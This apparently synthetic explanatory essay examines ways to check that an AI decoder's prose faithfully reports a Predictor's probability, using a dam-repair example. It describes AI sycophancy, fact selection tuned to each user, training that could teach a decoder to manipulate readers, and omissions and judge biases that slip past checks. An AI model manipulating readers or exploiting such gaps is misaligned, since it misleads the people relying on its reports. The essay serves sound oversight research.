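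In that version, the AI still told people that their theory was false. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a system that returns only a probability, such as 0.02, although the AI also tried to persuade by other means. If a verdict without evidence does so little to change beliefs, a probability-only system will leave many false beliefs in place, and a plain explanation could correct some of them without flattery or salesmanship.

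Halving the length of the replies made little difference here, but a length limit in the 2026 debate experiments eliminated the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. That limit was much tighter, at about a sixth of the usual length, and the topics also differed. One good fact may overturn a false belief about a past event, but few single facts can settle a question of policy.

The dam is more like the policy question, because there are true facts on both sides and what readers conclude depends on which ones they see. Telling the decoder to inform and not persuade wouldn't determine which facts it includes, so its prose could be as one-sided as the restaurant's explanation trace. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI has persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories as well as to give them up.

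## Checking the text against the probabilities behind it

A company that wants to turn the dam's probability of 0.35 into a paragraph can limit what the decoder may write, or let it write freely and test the text before the council reads it. Strict limits make the text less useful, and tests take computing time or need human readers. Nobody has been able to try these designs as a whole because there is no trained Predictor, but researchers have built and tested several of the parts.

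### Decisions that read only the number

Prose can't influence a program that uses only the probabilities. Suppose that setting money aside for the dam would cost the town $300,000, and that needing major repairs without a fund would cost an extra $1 million. Saving then makes sense if the chance of major repairs is above 0.3. The council can put this threshold into its budget software, which would start the fund at a probability of 0.35, regardless of the summary.

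Bengio and colleagues describe decisions of this kind and add a margin for the Predictor's errors. If the Predictor's answer is within δ of the posterior, then

ℓ + δ < Q(y | x) < h − δ implies ℓ < P_n(y | x) < h.

With an error of at most 0.03, the software can confirm that the posterior is above 0.3 only when the Predictor returns more than 0.33. If it returns 0.32, the posterior could be above or below 0.3, so the council needs a rule for such cases and another for "noprediction". Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that situations where withholding one is risky need a separate analysis. Assessing an old dam may be such a situation.

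This design prevents manipulation through wording, but it doesn't prevent a dishonest number or a badly chosen proposition. A threshold can even make a modest distortion matter more, since lowering the answer from 0.35 to 0.26 would be enough to keep the fund from starting. The main drawback is that someone must put a price on each outcome in advance. Taxpayers will also still want to know why the town is saving for repairs it probably won't need.

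### Fixed sentences and fixed rules for reasons

A fixed template gives the decoder no choice of words, and a program can confirm that the output matches it. The template can also state both sides, so that the decoder can't give only the frightening or only the comforting version of a fact: "The probability that the dam will need major repairs within ten years is 35%, and the probability that it won't is 65%." Running the template takes almost no compute. But it doesn't correct loaded wording in the proposition inserted into it, and several pages of such sentences would be hard to read.

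If the summary also gives reasons, a fixed rule can decide which ones. The Explainer proposes candidate statements, the Predictor scores each one and gives the chance of major repairs if it is true and if it is false, and a program ranks them. Suppose that it gets these results for the dam:

| Statement | Chance that it is true | Chance of major repairs if true | Chance of major repairs if false |
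|---|---|---|---|
| A record flood will hit the valley within ten years | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| The spillway has deep cracks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| The drains are in good condition | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The dam appears on the town's coat of arms | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

An obvious rule ranks statements by the gap between the last two columns. With room for two reasons, the summary would then mention the flood and the cracks, which are both alarming. Another rule ranks statements by how much knowing whether each one is true would reduce the expected squared error. This reduction is p(1 − p)(a − b)², where p is the chance that the statement is true and a and b are the two answers. It is 0.053 for the cracks, 0.023 for the drains and 0.017 for the flood, so the summary would mention the cracks and the drains. Both rules are explicit and easy to audit, but they leave the council with different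 impressions. Calling either rule neutral would be misleading, though the error-based one gives less weight to improbable disasters.

Whichever rule the designers choose, the summary should print both answers for each reason, because a list of reasons for and against would depend on how the Explainer phrased them. For example, "The spillway has deep cracks" raises the chance of repairs if true, and "The spillway has no deep cracks" lowers it.

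Fixing the rule in advance prevents the decoder from choosing reasons to suit each reader, but it doesn't make the rule fair. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) studies a game in which one player can influence a rational listener only by choosing what information to provide. Suppose a contractor plays it against the council, which will approve repairs to a dam if the chance that it will need them is at least 50%. He designs an inspection that rates as "serious" every dam that will need repairs and 54% of those that won't. Among dams with a 35% risk, 70% are rated "serious", and only half of those will need repairs. The council approves twice as many repairs as the dams need, even if it knows exactly how the inspection works. Someone without a stake in the answer should therefore choose the rule.

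Ranking also misses reasons that the Explainer never proposed and reasons that matter only together, such as the failure of two relief gates when either one would be enough. Two versions of the same reason may both rank high unless the program reranks the remaining candidates after each choice. With 200 candidates, a single ranking takes about 600 queries to the Predictor.

### Scoring the finished text

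A round-trip check allows free prose and then turns it back into propositions. It has four steps:

1. An extractor breaks the finished text into separate claims.
2. The Predictor scores each claim in factual syntax, using the context of the original question.
3. A judge, which could be a language model, estimates how strongly the text asserts each claim.
4. A program flags every claim whose strength differs from its score by more than a set tolerance.

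Suppose the decoder writes: "The dam has served the town well for sixty years. Its drains are in good condition, so it is unlikely to need major repairs within ten years." With a tolerance of 0.10, the check might give this result:

| Extracted claim | Strength in the text | Predictor's score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam has served the town for sixty years | 0.98 | 0.99 | No |
| The drains are in good condition | 0.95 | 0.50 | Yes |
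| The dam will need major repairs within ten years | 0.20 | 0.35 | Yes |

The check catches the invented certainty about the drains and the understated risk. But the extractor dropped the word "well", and the table has no row for the cracks in the spillway because the text never mentioned them.

Extraction is fairly accurate. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, tested a method called Claimify on 396 answers written by Microsoft's Copilot. For each sentence, a language model removes unverifiable content, looks for ambiguity and splits the rest into claims. With GPT-4o, 99% of the claims followed from the source text, and they covered 87.6% of its verifiable details. A round-trip check built on Claimify would therefore rarely flag a text for a claim it doesn't contain, but would miss about one verifiable detail in eight. Depending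 on the model, Claimify also set aside 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences as too ambiguous to interpret.

The larger problem is that Claimify deliberately drops opinions, advice and speculation, because it is built for fact-checking. It excluded a sentence about what regenerative medicine "could" do, and it cut "mind blowing" from a sentence about the speed of a spinning star. A round-trip check needs these words, because "could" can express a probability and "mind blowing" adds emphasis. *CREDENCE* (2026) has stricter instructions that forbid turning reported intentions into events. It also checks the result against a list of 27 reporting verbs, such as "claimed" and "denied", but a verb outside the list could still disappear unnoticed.

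An extractor can also mistake a report of a claim for the claim itself. While preparing their evaluation, Metropolitansky and Larson found that a model had turned a phrase about Einstein's recognition that light travels at a constant speed into a plain claim about light. If an extractor did the same to "the mayor's insistence that the dam is safe", the check would flag the text for claiming that the dam is safe, though the text only attributes that claim to the mayor.

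Keeping the attribution creates a different loophole. *TriQua* (2026) treats a reported opinion as the fact that somebody holds it, much as the Scientist AI's data do. Under this rule, a decoder could fill a paragraph with accurate quotations from people who think the dam is safe, and every claim would score close to 1. To catch this, the check would have to score each quoted opinion twice, once as a report and once as a claim about the dam.

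The strength of a claim needs a definition too. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses the probability that a reader would give the claim after reading the text. *MetaFaith* (2025) compares this strength with the model's own confidence and averages the differences:

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |strength − confidence|,

where N is the number of claims. With the Predictor's scores as the confidence, the paragraph about the dam gets 0.80, which looks respectable for a text with a serious error in it. Adding seven accurate but trivial claims would raise the score to 0.94. A check should therefore look at each claim separately.

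Averages can also reward evasive hedging. On a version of this score that weights all confidence levels equally, current models typically get between 0.5 and 0.7, and a model that never hedges gets 0.5. A decoder that always sounded 50% sure would get 0.75, because it would be off by only 0.25 on average.

An ordinary language model's confidence is hard to compare with its wording because different ways of estimating that confidence give different results. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated it from hidden states, from token probabilities and from the agreement between repeated samples. For the reasoning model QwQ-32B on very hard expert questions, these estimates averaged 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively, while the confidence expressed in its wording averaged 0.55. The wording was therefore far too cautious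 by the first estimate but only slightly too cautious by the second. The model answered just 11% of the questions correctly, so more confident wording would not have helped its users much. Matching words to a model's confidence is different from matching them to the facts, a distinction that *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) also makes. A Predictor would supply a single probability, which removes the need to choose between estimates, but a round-trip check would still test only whether the text agrees with the Predictor.

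The number of model calls is manageable for important documents. Metropolitansky and Larson ran two of Claimify's steps three times each and the last step once, so a sentence that passes every step takes seven calls. A ten-sentence summary needs about 70 calls before the Predictor scores anything.

### Asking readers what they infer

A more direct test gives the summary to people who haven't seen the number and asks them for the chance that the dam will need major repairs. Suppose the posterior is 0.35 and they infer 0.60. The size of the error, measured as the divergence from the posterior to the readers' belief, is

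0.35 × log₂(0.35 / 0.60) + 0.65 × log₂(0.65 / 0.40) ≈ 0.18 bits.

This is the extra loss a reader should expect under the logarithmic scoring rule if the posterior is right. It is zero only if the reader infers exactly 0.35. An error of 25 percentage points adds more loss near the ends of the scale. If the posterior were 0.01 and readers inferred 0.26, the divergence would be about 0.37 bits.

The test should calculate the divergence for each reader before averaging. If half the readers infer 0.05 and the other half 0.65, their average belief is exactly right at 0.35, but their average divergence is 0.45 bits. A second group should read only the template sentence, because people already have their own fears about dams. If that group infers 0.42, its divergence is about 0.015 bits, and most of the 0.18 bits comes from the summary.

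A reader test catches misleading tone, order and emphasis if they affect readers' answers to the researchers' question. It can't show whether the posterior is right. It also needs new readers for each test, so a company could test only a sample of its summaries.

Since the test produces a number, developers may want to train the decoder to reduce it. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* describes similar training, in which the reward for each passage is the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader gives to the true answer.

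Besides favoring a false "25%" for worried readers, such a reward could favor manipulation. If people who read "35%" infer 0.42, a soothing story about the keeper who inspects the dam every morning might lower their estimate to 0.35, and training would favor the story. Over many rounds, training could find the anecdotes, omissions and tones that move readers most reliably, and the decoder would learn to manipulate people's beliefs, even though the developers wanted those beliefs to be accurate.

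The soothing story would also get a perfect score on a test, but testing doesn't train the decoder to produce such stories, and a decoder that nobody has trained on readers is unlikely to produce just the right one by accident. When a summary fails, developers can look for a visible cause, such as a missing percentage, and change a rule that anyone can read.

The distinction weakens if developers test fifty decoders and keep the one with the lowest divergence, because they are then selecting text for its effect on people. Bengio and colleagues forbid such selection for the Predictor, and developers would have to extend the ban to decoders. They could also set a passing score for the reader test in advance, instead of using the test to rank decoders.

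### Changing one thing at a time

Minimal-pair tests compare two inputs that differ in a single respect. The paraphrase, translation and wording tests that Bengio and colleagues suggest for the Predictor are of this kind, and they add tests of contradiction and entailment. For the dam, the pairs might look like this:

| What changes | Example | What the Predictor should return |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The dam will need major repairs" and "Major repairs to the dam will be necessary" | The same probability |
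| Translation | The same claim in English and in French | The same probability |
| Contradiction | "The dam will need major repairs" and "The dam will not need major repairs" | Probabilities that add up to 1 |
| Entailment | "The dam will need a new spillway, which is a major repair" and "The dam will need major repairs" | A probability for the broader claim that is at least as high |
| Factual or communication-act wording | "The dam is safe" and "The mayor said that the dam is safe" | Probabilities that may differ widely |

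These tests are easy to run and require no knowledge of the dam. They detect a Predictor that responds to surface wording or treats a report as a fact. But a Predictor that gave every factual claim a probability of 0.5 would pass the first four, so the tests also need to include claims with known answers.

*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) suggests another pair of cases, with the same probability but different amounts of evidence. A reasoner who starts with no view about a coin and sees k heads in n tosses should put the chance of heads on the next toss at (k + 1)/(n + 2). This is 0.5 after 1 head in 2 tosses and also after 49 heads in 98. If eight more heads follow, the answer should rise to 0.83 in the first case but only to 0.54 in the second. Adding the same new evidence to both cases can show whether a model takes into account the amount of evidence it already had.

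The same method works for prose if researchers change only the user's stated opinion. One user writes "I think the dam is fine", another writes "I think the dam is dangerous", and a third gives no opinion. The decoder receives the same probability, 0.35, and the same scored statements each time. Keeping these inputs fixed avoids a problem with most tests of flattery, where the user's opinion can be evidence. Here, any such evidence should affect the Predictor's number before the decoder writes, so the decoder has no good reason to describe the dam differently.

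Bhalla and Gligorić define sycophancy through a comparison of this kind, with what the model would have said if the user had taken the opposite view. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) adds a case where the user gives no opinion, because agreement isn't sycophantic if the model would have given the same answer anyway. The effect can reverse a model's verdict. In an example from *SyPS* (2026), a model told a Reddit user who wanted payment for emotional labor that they were in the wrong, but sided with them when the request was worded to seek validation.

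Researchers would then compare what readers infer from each version. If readers infer 31.5% from the summary for the dam's owner and 42% from the one for campaigners, the difference is 0.45 in log-odds. One pair isn't enough to establish the cause of the difference, because any rewording changes the output somewhat. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested several kinds of pressure on models that take both text and images, with several paraphrases of each. The spread between kinds of pressure was only 2.1 times the spread between paraphrases of the same kind. A test of the decoder would therefore need many wordings of each opinion.

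Comparing the claims extracted from each version is more useful than comparing style. If the owner's summaries usually mention the drains and the campaigners' usually mention the cracks, the decoder is selecting facts to suit the user, even if every sentence is accurate. Comparing style would miss a lot. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models' reasoning under a biased prompt had almost the same length, grammar, vocabulary and sentiment as their unbiased reasoning.

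### What can still get through

An omission that is the same for every user can pass all the tests of the finished text. Suppose the summary gives a 35% chance of major repairs and a 50% chance that the drains are in good condition, but leaves out possible cracks in the spillway. Both claims match the Predictor's scores, readers infer 0.35 for major repairs, and the text doesn't change with the user's opinion. But the council won't send anyone to look for cracks. The ranking rule would have included them, as long as the Explainer had proposed them.

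Automated reviewers don't yet reliably catch misleading omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested openly available models on news previews that mislead by leaving things out, and found that the models often failed to compare the preview with the full story. A checklist could help people make that comparison. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight common types of omission in news, including missing comparisons, consequences and background. But any summary contains some of these omissions. Real news simplified complex issues more often than misinformation did, so counting omissions won't separate honest texts from misleading ones.

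The check can also miss a tone that is the same for everyone and doesn't change the probability readers infer. Readers of a warm, authoritative summary might infer exactly 0.35 and still be less likely to ask for a second opinion. Researchers could measure that effect separately, but only if they thought to look for it.

The automated checks can also miss errors if the judge and the decoder learned from similar text. Suppose both treat "probably not" as 35%, while people take it to mean 25%. The decoder writes the phrase, the judge approves it, and readers underestimate the risk. Gani and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed well with people on short texts, with a correlation of 0.88. But the correlation could be perfect even if a judge read every phrase as ten percentage points higher than people do. Developers should therefore compare the judge's percentages directly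 with people's. Using a judge from a different company would help only if it had learned to interpret the phrases differently from the decoder.

Developers can also test the checker by planting errors. For example, they could take 200 sound summaries and alter 100 of them by inflating a claim, removing an important reason or adding praise. They could then count how many altered summaries the checker finds and how many unaltered ones it wrongly flags. This measures the checker without relying on its own assessment of the text, but only for the kinds of error the developers thought to plant.
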